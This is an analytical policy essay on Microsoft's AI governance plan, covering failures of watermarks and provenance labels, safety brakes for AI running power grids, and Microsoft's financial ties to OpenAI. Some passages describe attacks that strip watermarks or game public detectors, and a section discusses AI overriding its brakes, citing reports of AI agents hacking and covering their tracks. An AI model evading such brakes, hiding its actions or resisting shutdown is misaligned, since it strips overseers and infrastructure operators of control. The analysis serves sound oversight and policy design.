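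Many tools never add a mark. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) examined 50 AI image generators and found machine-readable marks in the output of 19 and visible ones in the output of nine. The study counted an obscure app the same as a Google product, so the share of AI images with a mark may be higher than the share of generators that add one. But anyone who wanted to deceive people could pick one of the 31 generators without machine-readable marks. A person who runs an open model at home can also delete the code that adds the mark.

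Manifests are easy to lose by accident. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of AI labels, points out that a screenshot creates a new file without one. Social media platforms also routinely strip the data when people upload files. The Washington Post tested this with an AI video, and no platform it tried kept the data, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube disclosed anything, and viewers had to click through to a description to see it.

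Watermarks are more durable. The survey reports that SynthID, Google's image watermark, survives common edits more than 99 percent of the time. But Young and colleagues cite research in which deliberate attacks removed invisible watermarks almost perfectly, with little damage to the image or sound.

Even when a mark survives, the platform has to read it and show something to the user. The publication Indicator posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms in 2025, and the platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, about a third. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives these results:

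| Platform | Share of AI items labeled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About half |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

These were easy cases, because Indicator used well-known tools and wasn't trying to hide anything. Some failures came from incompatible formats. Meta's generator used a tag from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. Instagram recognized some of the tagged images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. The other platforms could start reading the tag, but anyone can add, change or delete it because it has no cryptographic signature.

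### Real photographs with an AI label

An accurate label can also mislead people. Young and colleagues describe how an attacker could discredit a real news photograph by uploading it to an AI tool and making a trivial edit. The tool would correctly sign the result as AI-edited, and the whole photograph would look fake on a platform that displayed only a short AI label. The researchers suggest that platforms show which part changed and, where possible, a small copy of the original.

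An attacker could also take a screenshot of an AI picture and sign it with a certificate stolen from a camera. The picture would then pass as a photograph until someone reported the theft and the maintainers of the trusted list removed the certificate.

Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints to see how often the checks could be relied on. A fingerprint is a code computed from an image, which investigators can compare with a database of known images. Only 20 combinations gave high confidence, and all of them depended on a valid manifest, either attached to the file or recovered through a watermark. Because most files have no manifest, this doesn't mean that a third of files pass. Microsoft helped found C2PA and has an interest in promoting it, but Young and colleagues openly discuss the standard's limits.

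Young and colleagues recommend that makers of public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results. This would prevent some false accusations, but people might come to distrust anything without a record. That would hurt someone who filmed a human rights abuse on an old phone.

### Microsoft's own images and LinkedIn

In July 2023, Microsoft promised to sign AI images from Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator automatically, using the C2PA standard. It expected to finish the engineering by the end of that year. The 2025 study of 50 generators found C2PA data in Bing Image Creator's output, so Microsoft had kept its promise for at least that product. In the blueprint, Microsoft had also said its signing service would handle video, but in its July commitment it mentioned only images.

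Microsoft also owns LinkedIn, which said in 2024 that it would use C2PA records to label AI video. LinkedIn tied for first in Indicator's March 2026 test but still missed a third of the items. Meta was partly to blame because its generator did not appear to add C2PA data, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee.

### What Europe and California require

The European Union has turned much of Microsoft's third duty into law, dividing responsibility between the companies that provide AI tools and the people who publish the results. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text. New systems have had to comply since August 2, 2026, and those already on the market had until December 2, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent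 of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

Publishers must disclose AI text on matters of public interest and deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people, places or events. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* notes that the duty is lighter for satire, fiction and art. The text rule doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text and a person or organization takes editorial responsibility for it, according to Usercentrics, which sells compliance software. This is close to Smith's idea of making a draft your own. The exemption covers only the publisher's disclosure, so the provider still has to mark the text, even though text watermarks are weak.

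The EU finalized a voluntary code in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Companies can use the code to show that they comply. Signatories must combine several techniques, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The European Commission counted about 190 signatories, including Microsoft, by the end of July.

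California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on August 2. An amending bill, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), had delayed it from January. The act covers image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users, but not text generators. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The hidden disclosure includes the provider's name, the system's version and the date. None of these identifies the user, so the law largely avoids Smith's concern about anonymous speech. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to Compliance Hub.

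The law requires disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Young and colleagues consider this unachievable, because novices can remove visible marks and skilled attackers can remove hidden ones.

They also see a danger in public detectors. An attacker can alter an image slightly, run it through the detector, and repeat until the detector no longer finds the watermark. They advise companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before opening a detector to the public.

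After the law took effect, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 companies, including Google, Microsoft and the music generator Suno. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognized all of the company's own images, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Someone who doesn't know which tool made a picture would also have to try several detectors. Shared watermarks would help, and Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, lists OpenAI, Apple and Nvidia among Google's partners.

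From January 2027, California will also require large online platforms to look for provenance data, keep it where technically feasible, and show users when it reliably indicates that AI made or substantially altered something. This addresses the failures in Indicator's tests more directly than anything in Microsoft's 2023 plan, which gave platforms no separate duty. California will also bar websites that host AI models for others from knowingly offering generators that leave out the required disclosures. Camera and phone makers will have to let buyers add provenance data to what they capture, starting with devices produced in 2028.

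Young and colleagues warn that the platform rule could backfire because it refers to "widely adopted specifications", a phrase broad enough to include unsigned tags like the one Meta used. A platform could then comply by showing users information that anyone with a photo editor could have changed.

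## Safety brakes for AI that runs critical infrastructure

Microsoft also proposed rules for AI that operates physical systems, such as power grids, water supplies and city traffic. This AI would need a safety brake to disengage it if it misbehaved, and it could run only in a licensed datacenter that had a second brake. A datacenter could therefore need a license even if it hosted no frontier model.

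Microsoft took the idea of safety brakes from elevators. In the 1850s, people thought Elisha Otis's elevators were too dangerous to ride. At a New York fair in 1854, Otis cut the cable of an elevator raised above a crowd, and the brake caught the car. GeekWire reported that Smith used the same comparison before the Senate. The comparison has an important weakness. A stopped elevator is usually safe, but a power grid still needs balancing after the AI that balanced it has stopped.

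### Which systems would need brakes

Microsoft left the list of covered systems to the government. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has identified 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, communications and emergency services. Most AI in those sectors does low-risk work, so Microsoft suggested starting with systems that meet four criteria. Here they are applied to two systems that a power company might use:

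| Criterion | AI that balances the grid | Customer service chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Takes decisions or actions that affect a large network | Yes, it adjusts power plants across a region | No |
| Processes or directs physical inputs and outputs | Yes, it reads sensors and controls batteries | No |
| Operates at least partly on its own | Yes, it sends instructions every few seconds | Yes |
| Poses a significant risk of large-scale harm | Yes, it could cause a blackout | No |

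Other systems are harder to classify. A program might only recommend changes, while the employee on duty approves 500 of them per shift and almost never rejects one. That program is arguably semi-autonomous, though its maker would probably disagree.

In September, Smith narrowed the starting list to "highly capable" AI systems that would risk large-scale harm "if they were to fail". The May version seems better because a small, specialized program can also black out a region, and an intruder can misuse a system that hasn't failed.

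Both versions cover only AI that someone has deliberately put in charge of infrastructure. An AI agent that broke into a power company's controls could do the same damage without appearing on the government's list.

### The four steps

Under Microsoft's plan, the government would define the class of high-risk systems, developers would build in safety brakes, operators would test and monitor the systems, and the AI would run only in licensed facilities.

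Microsoft was inconsistent about who would build the brakes. The blueprint's foreword assigns the job to the operators of the systems, its main text assigns it to "system developers", and Smith's testimony assigns it to "AI developers". A grid might involve three companies: one that trained the model, a software firm that turned it into a grid-balancing program, and the grid operator. The software firm is probably the best choice, because it knows what instructions its program can send and can work out with the grid operator which ones are dangerous. The company that trained the model may not know that anyone is using its model for a grid.

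Microsoft wanted testing to make it "provable" that humans could remain in control at all times. Nobody can currently prove this about a large model's behavior, because testers can try only some of the situations that might arise. Regulators would do better to ask for proof about the brake, which is much easier to provide if the brake is a simple fixed limit, such as a rule against changing a plant's output by more than 50 megawatts a minute.

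### Balancing a power grid

The American grid runs at 60 hertz, but its frequency falls when demand for electricity exceeds supply. Suppose an AI system that balances a regional grid by sending instructions every four seconds misreads a faulty sensor and orders batteries supplying 1,000 megawatts to stop.

The region's spinning generators make up the difference for a moment, but they slow down as they do so. If they store 240,000 megawatt-seconds of energy in their motion, the frequency at first falls by:

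60 × 1,000 ÷ (2 × 240,000) = 0.125 hertz per second

If nothing else responded, the grid's frequency would fall to 59.5 hertz in four seconds. At about that level, automatic switches in much of the United States begin disconnecting customers to protect the rest of the grid.

The application's brake is a program that checks the AI's instructions before they reach any equipment. Because 1,000 megawatts is far over the limit, the brake blocks the order, leaves the batteries as they were and alerts the control room. If the AI keeps sending bad orders, the brake disconnects it. This must be automatic because four seconds is barely enough time for an employee to read the alert.

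If an intruder disables the checking program, the datacenter operator can still block the AI's outgoing messages or shut down its servers. This brake would work even if all the grid software had failed. It would probably come too late to stop the first bad order, but it could stop the hundreds that might follow.

A second brake in the datacenter adds protection only if it is independent of the first. In the blueprint's main text, Microsoft asked for a "second and separate layer of protection", but in the foreword, Smith wrote of the datacenter's ability "to apply these safety brakes". That could mean the datacenter would only have another way to trigger the same brake, which would be useless once an intruder had disabled it.

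Neither brake supplies electricity, so something else has to keep the grid running. Many power plants have controls that automatically raise output when the frequency falls. These controls help for a short time, but they don't schedule plants for the next hour. Ordinary control software has to do that, and it needs to be running already, with current data. The control room also needs trained people who can telephone the plants if the software fails.

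The most serious gap in Microsoft's proposal is the lack of a required fallback for when the brake shuts off the AI. Microsoft mentioned resilience in general terms, but none of its four steps requires a replacement to be ready. Without one, using the brake can cause a blackout, which is what the brake is meant to prevent. American reliability rules already require grid operators to plan for losing a control center, and allow up to two hours to get a backup fully working. A replacement for the AI would have to be ready much sooner.

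### Whether a cloud operator can know when to intervene

A cloud operator usually wouldn't know that the battery order was wrong. It can see that a server sent a short message, but an order to stop the batteries looks much like an order to start them. In its guidance for cloud customers, Microsoft says that those renting infrastructure or platforms "own the design and implementation of AI models and applications" and are responsible for the application's safety systems. Under that arrangement, the cloud operator controls the datacenter's safety brake but knows the least about the grid.

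A live reading of the frequency from the grid operator wouldn't help the datacenter much, because the frequency also falls when lightning hits a power line or a plant breaks down. The datacenter might then cut off the AI just as it was fixing the problem.

It would make more sense for the datacenter operator to follow orders from the grid's control room than to judge the AI's decisions itself. The operator could also act if the application's brake stopped sending a regular signal that it was working. It could respond on its own initiative to things it can see, such as an intruder on its network or an unexplained change to the model's files. Microsoft expected "close and regular coordination" between the AI system's operator, the infrastructure provider and regulators. A license would need to specify each party's duties, including who may order a stop and how quickly the datacenter must obey.

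### Whether stopping the AI is safe

A brake that triggers too often is also dangerous. An AI system that sends a set of instructions every four seconds sends 21,600 sets a day. If the brake wrongly rejected one set in 10,000, it would do so about twice a day. If each mistake shut down the AI, employees would soon look for a way to turn the brake off. Microsoft wrote that a brake could "slow something down or even bring it to a halt", and it should usually try the milder response first. The brake could reject a single instruction, then limit the AI to small changes, and disconnect it only if the trouble continued.

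Handing control back to people also has risks. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended. The confused pilots stalled the plane, and all 228 people aboard died. Grid employees who had watched an AI do their work for years might be similarly unprepared, so they would need regular practice running the grid without it.

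Human operators would also need information that does not come from the AI. Before the blackout of August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, an Ohio power company's alarm software failed, and the company's operators did not realize this for more than an hour.

An attacker who stole the right password could use the brake to disconnect the AI during a heat wave, when the grid had little power to spare. If many power companies used the same datacenter, one command could disconnect all their AI systems at once. Some interruptions could also be long. After the export controls of June 2026, the public went almost three weeks without Anthropic's newest models, and a power company that depended on one would have needed a fallback throughout.

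### Utilities with their own facilities

Under Microsoft's proposal, infrastructure operators could build their own facilities and qualify for a license "in their own right" instead of using Microsoft's cloud. This option matters for power grids because utilities have mostly kept real-time controls on their own equipment, and an internet failure could cut a utility off from a distant datacenter.

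A utility that hosted its own AI would understand both the grid and the computers, so it could better judge when to use the datacenter's brake. But one company would control both brakes, and a single mistake or stolen password could disable both. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring separate staff and access for each.

Small utilities might not have enough staff for that. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most serve small towns. If a license required the security of a frontier datacenter, these utilities would have to rent from a large cloud company or do without the AI. After the September hearing, Smith told GeekWire that a licensing system that was in effect open to only a few companies would be "a huge step backwards". To avoid that, regulators would have to set much lighter requirements for a water company's server room than for a site that trains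 frontier models.

### Whether the AI could override its brakes

Microsoft anticipated the objection that an AI more capable than people might work around its safety brakes, and answered it by citing the Alignment Research Center's 2023 finding that GPT-4 and Claude could not evade human oversight. That finding reasonably described the models of the time but did not show that brakes would hold against better ones. Microsoft accepted that researchers had to keep testing, and gave the need to "get ahead of the future" as a reason to regulate frontier models. Its answer no longer worked by 2026, because AI agents had carried out real hacks and at times tried to cover their tracks, according to a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026).

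A brake is more useful if it doesn't depend on the AI obeying an order to stop. For the power grid, the checking program and the fallback should run on a separate computer that the AI has no permission to change. This would not guarantee safety against a very capable system.

### Duties, laws and promises since 2023

In July 2023, Microsoft promised to include safety brakes in any system it built that used a highly capable model to control critical infrastructure. The promise did not cover systems that customers built on Azure. It probably required little of Microsoft at first, since Smith told senators two months later that "relatively few" AI systems had that kind of control.

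The US Department of Homeland Security published a framework on November 14, 2024, that divided responsibilities in a similar way. It assigns roles to cloud and computing providers, AI developers, and infrastructure owners and operators, according to Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024). For the grid, the cloud provider would secure the datacenter and watch for unusual activity, the developer would test the model for dangerous abilities, and the grid operator would monitor how well the model worked.

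The Department of Homeland Security's framework covers all 16 critical infrastructure sectors but is voluntary, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted DHS roles and responsibilities framework for Artificial Intelligence in critical infrastructure*. It therefore did not legally require anyone to install a brake or get a license. According to Alston & Bird, the department meant it to complement earlier measures, including the 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked two months after the framework's release.

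States have come close to requiring a way to shut AI down. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut those models down fully, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, a problem that Microsoft's four steps do not address. The title of the Montana bill that became the Right to Compute Act of 2025 mentioned shutdowns of AI-controlled infrastructure, but the final law requires only that deployers of such systems have a risk management policy. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require a shutdown mechanism either.

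The European Union's AI Act goes further, although its rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. People overseeing such a system must be able to stop it in a way that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". An AI system running a power grid would be difficult to stop safely without a working fallback.

Microsoft returned to the subject on September 14, 2026, when Microsoft AI released a draft code of conduct for its own models, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Under the draft, the models must never resist correction or shutdown and must treat any violation of the code as a failure, BNN Bloomberg reported. They also must not use deception, collusion or other means to stop authorized people or systems from reliably controlling them, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

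Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI models runs to 37 pages and would guide models from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Microsoft asked for public comments over six weeks and planned to use the code in training afterwards.

The code tries to make a model comply with an order to stop, whereas a safety brake stops the model even if it doesn't comply. A grid operator would want both. But the code applies only to Microsoft's own models, so it would not cover a grid-balancing system that ran an OpenAI model on Azure. Even for a grid that used one of Microsoft's models, the code doesn't settle whose order the AI should follow if the grid operator told it to continue and the datacenter operator told it to stop. Someone would need to decide that beforehand.

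## Microsoft's stake as OpenAI's compute provider

Much of Microsoft's plan would have applied to Microsoft itself. In 2023 the company ran datacenters that would have needed a license and resold an OpenAI model of a kind that would have needed one too. It had also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. The rules would have cost Microsoft money, but they could also have brought it customers.

### One developer on one cloud

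Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and invested again in 2021. In January 2023, four months before the blueprint, Microsoft (2023) announced a third investment, which it called "multibillion dollar" without giving the amount. Press reports put it at $10 billion. Azure was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and would run all its work, including research, products and the API that other businesses used.

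Microsoft had built the Iowa supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use, and the finished GPT-4 also ran on Azure. Microsoft put OpenAI's models into its own products, such as Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot, and resold access to them through the Azure OpenAI Service. OpenAI sold access to the same models directly, so the partners competed for some customers.

Microsoft's investments helped OpenAI pay for computing power, which it bought from Azure, so some of the money came back to Microsoft as revenue. Microsoft also earned money whether customers bought access to GPT-4 from it or from OpenAI. It passed part of the payments from its own sales to OpenAI. When customers bought from OpenAI, OpenAI passed part of the payment to Microsoft and also paid Microsoft for the computing.

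Microsoft had a direct financial interest in how a regulator would treat OpenAI. If the regulator had refused to license GPT-4's successor, Microsoft would have lost a product to resell, a share of OpenAI's sales and some of OpenAI's spending on Azure. Microsoft would probably have gained if the regulator had refused a competitor's model.

### Microsoft at each layer

Microsoft had a business at all five layers of the technology stack in its blueprint, and would have had duties at most of them.

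| Layer | Microsoft's position in 2023 | Its duty under the plan | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Bing Chat, GitHub Copilot, Office | Obey existing law, label AI-made media, perhaps get a license for the riskiest uses | No separate license for an ordinary product built on a licensed model |
| API services | Azure OpenAI Service | Know the customers it sells to directly | Sales to businesses that want a model with the licensing already done |
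| Models | Investor in OpenAI, with rights to use its models | None for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI would license; a license for any frontier model of its own | Less competition for OpenAI if other developers can't get licenses |
| Acceleration software | DeepSpeed, which it gives away | None | Nothing directly |
| Datacenters | Azure, including the Iowa site | A license, security, customer checks and a second safety brake | Business from developers that must use a licensed host |

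Microsoft would have had the most to do, and probably the most to gain, at the datacenter layer. Smith acknowledged that the rules would apply to his company. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he describes Microsoft as a company that both develops and deploys AI, and says datacenter security requirements should cover "the companies, including ours".

The plan also gave Microsoft a conflict of interest. As the datacenter operator, it would have helped the regulator confirm that OpenAI had the right licenses, but reporting a violation would have put at risk its investment in OpenAI, its revenue from OpenAI and the model inside its products. The plan's mutual checks would have applied because the two companies were legally separate, but Microsoft had almost as much reason to overlook a problem as if it had owned OpenAI. A law could address this by requiring an outside auditor wherever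 a host owns a large share of a developer, but Microsoft's outline has no such rule.

### How a license could favor large companies

Kapoor and Narayanan, the Princeton critics of licensing, warned in 2023 that licenses would concentrate the industry. Applied to Microsoft's datacenter license, the argument has four steps, and none of them requires Microsoft to have been insincere:

1. Much of the cost of a license is fixed. An operator needs security staff, audits and lawyers whether it has one building or fifty.
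2. Large companies already do most of the work. Azure's customers included banks and government agencies with strict security rules of their own. By May 2023, Microsoft also had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI and had completed roughly 600 reviews of sensitive uses.
3. Developers of highly capable models would have to use licensed datacenters, so they couldn't choose a cheaper operator without a license.
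4. Their business would therefore move to the operators that could most easily afford one.

A hypothetical example shows how much the fixed cost could matter. Suppose the license costs every operator $30 million a year. A large operator has 500,000 chips and a small one has 5,000, and each rents out its chips for 8,000 hours a year. The cost for each hour that a customer rents a chip is:

license cost per chip-hour = annual cost ÷ (number of chips × hours rented)

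Large operator: $30,000,000 ÷ (500,000 × 8,000) = $0.0075

Small operator: $30,000,000 ÷ (5,000 × 8,000) = $0.75

If both operators charge $2 an hour and made a profit of 40 cents an hour before the license, the large operator's profit falls by less than a cent an hour, while the small operator goes from a profit to a loss of 35 cents on every hour it sells. The small operator would need about 9,400 chips to break even. It could stop hosting highly capable models and keep its other customers, but it would lose what may be the fastest-growing part of its business.

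The example depends heavily on the first step. If the regulator asked less of small sites and the license cost the small operator $3 million, that would come to 7.5 cents an hour, and the operator would still make a profit. Microsoft's outline gives no way to tell which figure is more realistic.

The fourth step also needs care, because a license could hardly have sent more of OpenAI's work to Azure, which already had all of it. To gain business, Microsoft would have had to win other developers in competition with Amazon and Google. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) puts Amazon's share of the cloud market at more than 30 percent and Azure's at close to 20 percent, with Google further behind. If the argument holds, a license would therefore have favored a few large cloud companies, including Microsoft.

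Microsoft also had a reason to want smaller operators to get licenses. In 2023 it was renting chips from CoreWeave, then a small cloud company, because it didn't have enough of its own.

### Whether Microsoft's assurances answer the argument

Microsoft was asking for more oversight of itself, which is to its credit, but a company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. In the example, the small operator sells 40 million chip-hours a year. If it stops hosting and its customers move to the large operator, which has chips to spare, the large operator earns another $16 million at 40 cents an hour. If two small operators stopped hosting, the large one would recover the whole cost of its license.

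Legal liability would be a better counterweight because a company with more users would generally face more claims. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which Smith praised at the hearing, would have held AI companies liable when their products broke privacy or civil rights law or endangered the public. But liability was the senators' idea, and Microsoft's licensing plan didn't depend on it.

Microsoft's assurances that developers would have several vendors, that they could build their own facilities, and that a licensed operator needn't be a cloud giant help less than they seem to:

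- Amazon, Google and Microsoft would count as several vendors, so the plan could keep this promise even if every small operator left the market.
- Building a facility is realistic only for a developer with billions of dollars. OpenAI, the best-funded AI startup of 2023, relied on Microsoft.
- The remark about cloud giants comes from the discussion of critical infrastructure. It tells a power company that it may run its own AI, but not whether a small cloud company could afford to host a frontier model.

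Smith warned against a license that only a few big companies could get, which shows that he understood the problem. To prevent it, a law would need fees that rise with an operator's size, security rules that depend on what a site holds, and a deadline for the regulator's decisions. Without a deadline, a small company might wait a year for its license while Azure signed up its customers. Nobody drafted such rules, so Smith's reply is evidence of what he wanted but not of what the license would have done.

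A more convincing answer is that a license would have changed little at this end of the market, because the high cost of training had already excluded small companies. A company able to spend billions of dollars on a frontier datacenter will not be put off by $30 million a year.

This answer is weaker for deployment, where an operator with a few thousand chips can compete if it doesn't need an expensive license. When Smith shifted the plan's emphasis from training to deployment in September 2023, he moved more of the licensing burden to the part of the market where small operators had the best chance of competing.

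Microsoft had also offered to help governments set the threshold and write the license requirements. Regulators would have needed that help, since few officials had been inside a frontier datacenter. But Microsoft's engineers would naturally have based their advice on how they secured Azure. If the rules had followed that advice, Microsoft would have had little to change, while a company that protected its site differently might have had to rebuild. A regulator could reduce this risk by consulting small operators and by specifying results, such as how long a site must hold off a skilled intruder, instead of particular equipment.

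### A license without a duty to serve

Narechania and Sitaraman explain why the cloud business was concentrated before anyone proposed to license it. Datacenters are expensive to build, and customers find it expensive to leave a provider, partly because some providers charge "egress fees" for taking data out. Programmers also learn one company's system and write software for it, which attracts more customers. Some businesses have said that even a 20 percent discount would not persuade them to switch.

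Because of these switching costs, a temporary shortage of licensed hosts could have a lasting effect on the market. If only large operators were ready when licensing began, developers would move to them, and many would stay after smaller companies had qualified.

Narechania and Sitaraman also worry about what a company can do when it sells both a basic service and products that depend on it. A cloud company could give its own AI team the newest chips first, or charge an outside developer more than it charges its own products. They cite Microsoft's threat to cut off search rivals that licensed its data if they used it to train their own AI models.

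Their approach resembles Microsoft's in some ways. They organize regulation around the layers of the technology stack, and they want rules in place before harm occurs because antitrust cases take years. But their proposed tools are meant to limit market power. Regulators could require cloud systems to work together, forbid companies to discriminate among customers, or keep some businesses separate. Governments could also offer computing power of their own. Microsoft's outline of the datacenter license contains no such measures.

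The lack of a duty to serve is noticeable because Microsoft compared its license to the regulation of telecommunications network operators. American telephone companies have traditionally had to serve anyone who makes a reasonable request, and the law forbids them to discriminate unreasonably in what they charge. With such a duty, Azure might have had to offer OpenAI's competitors terms similar to OpenAI's, and a supercomputer reserved for one developer would have been hard to justify.

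A duty to serve customers would conflict with the duty to turn away dangerous ones, so a law would have to list the acceptable reasons for refusal. A provider could refuse a developer for lacking a license, but not for competing with the provider's partner.

Narechania and Sitaraman mostly describe what companies in concentrated markets can do, and give fewer examples of what cloud companies have done to AI developers. They also grant that combining layers can be useful, as when a cloud company designs chips for its own workloads. They expected many fields to have only one or a few foundation models, which looks doubtful for language models, since dozens had passed the European compute threshold by mid-2025. Their argument about concentration is stronger for chips and for the cloud, which Microsoft's second proposed license would cover.

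### What competition authorities concluded

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet and the AI developer Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. The FTC's staff reported a year later that the cloud companies had received rights to a share of the AI developers' revenue or profits, and in some cases a degree of control or exclusivity. The developers had also agreed to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services.

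The staff identified three possible harms. The partnerships could make computing power and skilled engineers harder for other companies to get, make it more expensive for a developer to change clouds, and give the cloud company sensitive technical and business information that its competitors lacked. The report did not find that anyone had broken the law, and two of the five commissioners dissented from part of it.

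Microsoft's plan could have given the company even more of the kind of information that worried the FTC's staff, because the law would have required Microsoft to collect it. If a competitor of OpenAI rented chips from Azure, Microsoft might learn when the competitor was training a new model and roughly how large the model was. Banks that handle secrets for competing clients keep some departments from sharing information with others. A datacenter license could require the same, but Microsoft's proposal doesn't mention this.

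Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked the narrower question of whether the partnership counted as a merger it could review. It opened its inquiry in December 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman. That episode suggested both the extent and the limits of Microsoft's influence. The board gave Microsoft almost no warning of the dismissal, but Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and any employees who followed him put the board under great pressure.

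In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It believed that Microsoft had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019 but had not gained actual control. OpenAI had also become less dependent on Microsoft for computing power that January, which counted against a finding of control. The CMA added that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. In a separate inquiry that ended in July 2025, a CMA panel found that competition in cloud services was not working well and recommended a closer investigation of Amazon and Microsoft.

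Neither authority considered whether licensing would strengthen Microsoft's position. Their work supports the incumbency argument's premise that a developer can become dependent on its cloud provider, but not its prediction that a license would worsen that dependence.

### How the partnership changed

The exclusive arrangement of 2023 ended in stages.

| Agreement | Where OpenAI could buy computing power | Where it could offer its API |
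|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Azure only | Azure only |
| January 2025 | Elsewhere, if Microsoft declined to supply new capacity | Azure only |
| October 2025 | Anywhere, with another $250 billion promised to Azure | Azure only, except for US national security customers |
| April 2026 | Anywhere, with Azure as the primary partner | Any cloud |

Hyde reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI continue partnership to "drive the next phase of AI"* that the January 2025 change gave Microsoft a right of first refusal. OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the chance to supply new capacity before going to anyone else. The change came with the announcement of Stargate, a project to build AI datacenters across the United States. Microsoft (2025) stressed that it would keep its exclusivity over OpenAI's API under a contract that ran through 2030.

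In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. Microsoft (2025) valued its roughly 27 percent stake afterward at about $135 billion, which implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to provide OpenAI's compute, and both companies gained more freedom to work with others.

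The October contract also included private versions of the thresholds Microsoft had wanted governments to set. Several of its terms lasted until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An independent panel of experts had to verify any claim that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Until then, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI itself, it had to stay within compute limits.

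Six months later the companies simplified the arrangement. Under the amended agreement, which OpenAI (2026) published on April 27, OpenAI's revenue payments no longer depend on its technical progress and run through 2030, up to a total cap. Commercial reasons may explain the change, but two companies with billions of dollars at stake replaced a test of ability with a date and an amount of money, an option that a regulator with a capability threshold would not have had.

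Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to others. New OpenAI products will still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reports that Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and that some of Microsoft's Copilot products now use Anthropic's Claude models.

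### OpenAI's other suppliers

By November 2026 OpenAI had signed contracts for $730.4 billion of computing power, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which keeps a running count. The largest is a five-year, $300 billion contract with Oracle, which Scott (2026) describes in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*. Microsoft's $250 billion is about a third of the total. The count uses each contract's face value, which for some is a maximum, and most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so actual spending could be quite different.

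Amazon is now both a supplier to OpenAI and an investor in it, as Microsoft was in 2023. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon has invested $50 billion for a stake of roughly 5 percent. Smaller companies have also won contracts. Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026) reports that the cloud company TensorWave agreed in November 2026 to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity over six years.

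The 457 megawatts in TensorWave's contract would run around 150,000 chips if each needs about 3 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. The hypothetical $30 million license from the earlier example would then cost about 2.5 cents per chip-hour. That is more than three times what the large operator would pay, but small compared with a price of $2. A fixed cost would therefore do little harm to a newcomer that already had a contract this size, but more harm to a company with 5,000 chips that hoped to win one.

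Microsoft has also become a large customer of other companies' datacenters. AIStockWire counts $70.9 billion in contracts under which Microsoft buys computing power, more than any other company except OpenAI and Anthropic. If a license drove out small operators, Microsoft could now lose some of its own suppliers.

### What this does to the plan

In 2023 a regulator could have learned nearly everything that mattered about GPT-4 by looking at OpenAI and Azure. It would now have to license and inspect sites run by Oracle, Amazon, TensorWave and others, each of which might hold a copy of a model's weights. It would also have to add up OpenAI's computing across all of them.

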